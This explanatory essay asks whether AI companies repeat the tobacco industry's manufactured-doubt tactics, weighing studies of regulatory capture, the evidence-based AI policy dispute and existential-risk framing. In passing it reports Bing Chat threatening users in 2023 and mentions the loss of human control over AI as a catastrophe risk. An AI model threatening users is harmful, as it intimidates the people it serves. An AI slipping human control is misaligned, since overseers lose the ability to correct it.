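Some critics think AI developers are repeating the cigarette companies' methods. Others think developers do the reverse, exaggerating distant dangers so that people overlook present ones. Developers' defenders think the comparison fails, because developers warn the public about their own products and much of the uncertainty about AI is real.

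### Evidence that the pattern is repeating

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over lawmakers or regulators that their decisions serve the industry instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways AI companies could cause this. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the researchers also drew on studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

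| Group | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, political donations |
| Conflicting roles | 3 | Officials who take jobs with companies they regulated |
| Market influence | 4 | A dominant company dictating technical standards |
| Evading the law | 6 | Ignoring privacy law, punishing whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, overselling a technology |

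They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They found 75 of the articles, all from Reuters, by searching around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the first three global AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two people read each article separately, then agreed on a final list.

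The readers found 249 instances, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. They also found an argument justifying the conduct in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

These totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They built the private collection from stories about regulation and capture, so it was bound to contain many instances. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from that collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 articles as coverage of the four events, which makes the sample sound more systematic than it was.

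The readers also disagreed a great deal at first. They marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. For example, one reader counted a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defence firm as economic coercion of a government, and the other didn't. They dropped this case after narrowing the definition to explicit threats. Discussion can correct oversights like this, but two other readers might well have reached a different total.

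Only a few of the 27 patterns concern evidence of harm. Lobbying, hype and breaches of copyright may all be objectionable, but a company can engage in them without creating doubt about whether its product is harmful. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who also studied capture, accept in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that industry participation is an important part of making policy. The count is fairly good evidence that AI companies try to shape the rules in familiar ways, but weak evidence that they manufacture doubt. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how far any of this changed the rules.

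### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A more specific argument that history is repeating concerns demands for evidence before regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Several members of Congress opposed it on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

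Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this standard can prevent the evidence from being produced. Companies disclose what suits them, and researchers study what is easy to measure. For instance, developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group and check that it doesn't, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to detect. A government that acts only on strong existing evidence will neglect these subtler harms. If it also declines to make companies disclose more, the evidence will stay weak and the government will still have a reason to wait.

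They compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green's "always" goes too far, because when a drug regulator demands proof, the seller has to wait. Similar wording is also poor evidence of similar motives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns of severe risks from AI, has called for a "sober, fact-based" approach, according to Lawfare.

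Their main target was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement by seventeen researchers (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It called for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", arguing that a law written without understanding the risk could do more harm than good. The researchers wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Restricting a model achieves little, for example, if a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library.

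This is a reasonable request, and the statement by Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, early-warning tests and reports of harm after release, rather than simply waiting. They proposed agreeing in advance which findings should trigger which government responses. Such a list would specify how much proof is enough, which Kehoe and the cigarette companies never did, and would make it much harder for a company to keep raising the standard.

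Casper and colleagues reply that the statement's goals were too vague to achieve anything. They also point out that the statement didn't disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen signatories. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers needed to know about these ties to decide how far to trust the signatories' judgment, though the ties don't make the argument about marginal risk wrong.

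The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do with its product, from process regulation, which governs how the company does it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce evidence at low cost. They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, documenting risk assessments and reporting incidents.

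Several of the seventeen, including Bommasani, then worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto. The report counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harm. It recommends adopting disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harms while the evidence is still incomplete. That answers most of the charge of delay, but there is still disagreement about how much evidence should justify restricting a model itself.

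Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, holds the position that Casper and colleagues attack. He wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Under this approach, nobody has a duty to find out what those risks are, and investors in AI companies benefit as long as the risks remain unknown.

### Future risks as a distraction

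Cigarette companies said too little about danger, but Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks AI companies say too much about the wrong kind. He makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making.

He argues from the order of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. By early 2023 politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information. That March, Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter on the risk of extinction. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May letter's words and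 then praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

In his view, the warnings helped the companies by making present harms look small and by making the companies seem like the only people able to control the larger danger. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) calls a similar explanation for the warnings cynical, though it otherwise treats the tobacco comparison as informative.

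The sequence is suggestive but doesn't establish a motive. Kayser-Bril cites no internal document, and the May letter's signatories also included university scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no model to sell. To show that the warnings distracted from present harms, someone would have to measure whether attention to those harms fell as the warnings spread.

The news study offers a rough test of his theory. Birhane and colleagues grouped the arguments people used to justify capture under 11 headings, including innovation, red tape, competitiveness and the national interest. The danger of extinction wasn't among them. This doesn't refute him, since a distraction might not appear as an explicit argument, but it suggests that companies and their allies relied mainly on the usual arguments against regulation.

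Kayser-Bril also acknowledges that technology companies still use the older method. In a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. Meta also develops AI, so it could dispute a gradual harm in court while the AI industry warns of a sudden one.

### Reasons the comparison may fail

Unlike cigarette companies, AI developers have warned their customers that their products might kill everyone. They have also published unwelcome test results and sometimes delayed models because of them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) records that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI both asked for more regulation in 2023.

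Outsiders also have a kind of access that Kehoe's critics lacked. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* named DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 among the leading models, and anyone can download the weights of both. A researcher can remove such a model's safeguards, repeat a test a thousand times and publish the result without asking the developer.

Much of the uncertainty would exist even if every company were candid. The California report states that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

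AI companies' requests for regulation are weaker evidence of good faith than they seem. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the EU to regulate businesses that build products on general-purpose models, instead of the companies that make the models. When Google's chief executive praised the EU's privacy law as a template for AI, some analysts suspected that he liked it because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws can lead to regulatory capture, because the companies know much more than the lawmakers.

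Some executives have also paid to oppose regulation. Birhane and colleagues report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among the backers of political groups that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

### Where the three accounts differ

Each account leads to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Point | If the pattern is repeating | If the method is reversed | If the comparison fails |
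|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | More alarming than public statements | Less alarming about the future, more so about the present | Much the same as public statements |
| Uncertainty | Companies create or prolong it | Companies exaggerate distant risks and neglect present harms | Independent researchers share it |
| Burden of proof | Critics must prove harm | Companies write their own rules | Companies accept part of the burden |
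| Independent data | Scarce, because companies withhold them | Enough to show present harms, but ignored | Enough to check the main claims |
| Speed of change | An excuse to dismiss old studies | A reason to talk about the next model | The main reason evidence lags |

The best evidence against the cigarette companies was that their own scientists had found carcinogens in smoke while the companies denied there was proof of harm. Birhane and colleagues, Casper and colleagues and Kayser-Bril cite no comparable document about an AI model. In the closest example, Microsoft withheld an explanation rather than denying something it knew. Its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the cause.

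The lack of incriminating documents from AI companies offers little reassurance. An outsider in 1960 would have found hardly any incriminating tobacco papers, because most came out through lawsuits decades later. AI companies may also write less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice leaves a cleaner record whether or not its product is safe. Rules requiring developers to document risks would remove that advantage.

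The cigarette companies paid for a research council partly to keep open the question of whether smoking caused disease. None of these critics identifies an AI equivalent. They describe something closer to the history of lead, where one side held most of the data. A developer that never studies a harm, or studies it and publishes nothing, leaves uncertainty in place without paying to maintain it. This can do as much damage as manufactured doubt, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer intended that uncertainty.

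**Burden of proof.** In the United States, a developer can generally release a model without first convincing a regulator that it is safe, so the default resembles the Kehoe paradigm. The EU puts more of the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 evidence-seeking measures and partly adopted five, while the US government had adopted one, a public institute for testing AI. California has since passed a disclosure law.

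AI developers sometimes hold back a product voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. That counts in their favour, but it doesn't clearly separate them from the earlier industries, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. The Ethyl Corporation voluntarily stopped selling leaded gasoline in May 1925 and resumed about a year later.

AI falls between lead and tobacco in the availability of independent data. Outsiders can study how a model behaves if its weights are public, but that doesn't show them what happens to the people who talk to a different, private model every day. The defenders' point about open models is therefore strong on what AI can do but weak on how it affects its users.

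AI models change much faster than cigarettes did. A cigarette sold in 1964 was similar enough to one sold in 1950 that studies of smokers could build on one another for years. The California report's list from March 2025 also included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both companies had replaced them with much stronger models well before October 2026. A two-year study of either would describe a product few people still used. The developer could truthfully say that the results applied to an old version, and could say the same about the next study, so it would benefit from doubt without having manufactured it.

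Companies can also use new versions of a product to deflect evidence about earlier ones, as cigarette makers did when they advertised filters to smokers worried by research on older brands. Researchers can respond by studying features that persist from one AI model to the next, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. If the harm comes from such a feature, a new version doesn't make the evidence obsolete.

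### Harms that build up slowly among users

The parallel with the earlier industries is closest for gradual harms, such as biased decisions or emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these can affect many people and still be hard to detect. Suppose that 2 percent of people develop some disorder in a given year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 2.4 percent, a relative risk of 1.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 21,000 heavy users and 21,000 other people. Among 100 million heavy users, the same increase would mean 400,000 extra cases a year.

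Even a study that large might not settle the matter, because loneliness could be a confounder. If 40 percent of heavy users and 20 percent of other people were lonely, and loneliness tripled the risk, heavy users would have about 1.3 times the risk of other people (1.8 divided by 1.4) even if chatbots were harmless. A company could raise this reasonable objection in good faith.

Fisher complained that nobody could assign people at random to smoke, but an AI developer can randomly assign users different versions of a chatbot and compare how the groups fare. With users' consent and proper safeguards, it could often find out in months what outsiders might argue about for years. If it doesn't run such a study, or withholds the result, the question of how the chatbot affects users stays open largely by the developer's choice.

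Some of the neglect is unrelated to concealment. Hiscott cites an analysis of 100 influential AI papers, which found that only 2 percent mentioned any possible negative effect. Those papers dated from 2008 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and many of their authors were probably just trying to make their systems work better. The result for the public can still be similar, because harms go undiscovered when nobody looks for them.

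Kayser-Bril's argument is most useful here because, whatever executives intend, their warnings about extinction may lead a government with limited staff to spend less time on bias or dependence. Regulators can already measure those harms. Bommasani and colleagues include discrimination, scams and faked intimate images among the risks they want studied, so taking present harms seriously is compatible with evidence-based policy.

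### The risk of catastrophe

An AI catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted epidemic or the loss of human control over AI systems, has no series of earlier cases to count. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had carried a one in four chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of nine successes in a row (0.75^9 ≈ 0.08).

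Governments therefore have to rely on tests, near misses and reasoning about what could happen. This can work. Casper and colleagues note that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. But that prediction rested on chemistry that other scientists could check, and researchers have no comparably settled theory of how advanced AI will behave. Honest experts can look at the same test results and disagree widely about the danger.

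The tobacco comparison is weakest on catastrophic risk, because leading developers publicly acknowledge it. They have a commercial interest in a narrower claim, that their safeguards are good enough for them to keep building and selling more powerful models. They need customers and officials to regard that claim as settled, much as Purdue needed doctors to believe that addiction was rare. If developers misled the public about catastrophic risk, they would therefore be more likely to offer false reassurance than to manufacture doubt. To detect this, outsiders would need records of test failures, attempts to get around safeguards and incidents inside the company, and they depend on developers for most of those records.
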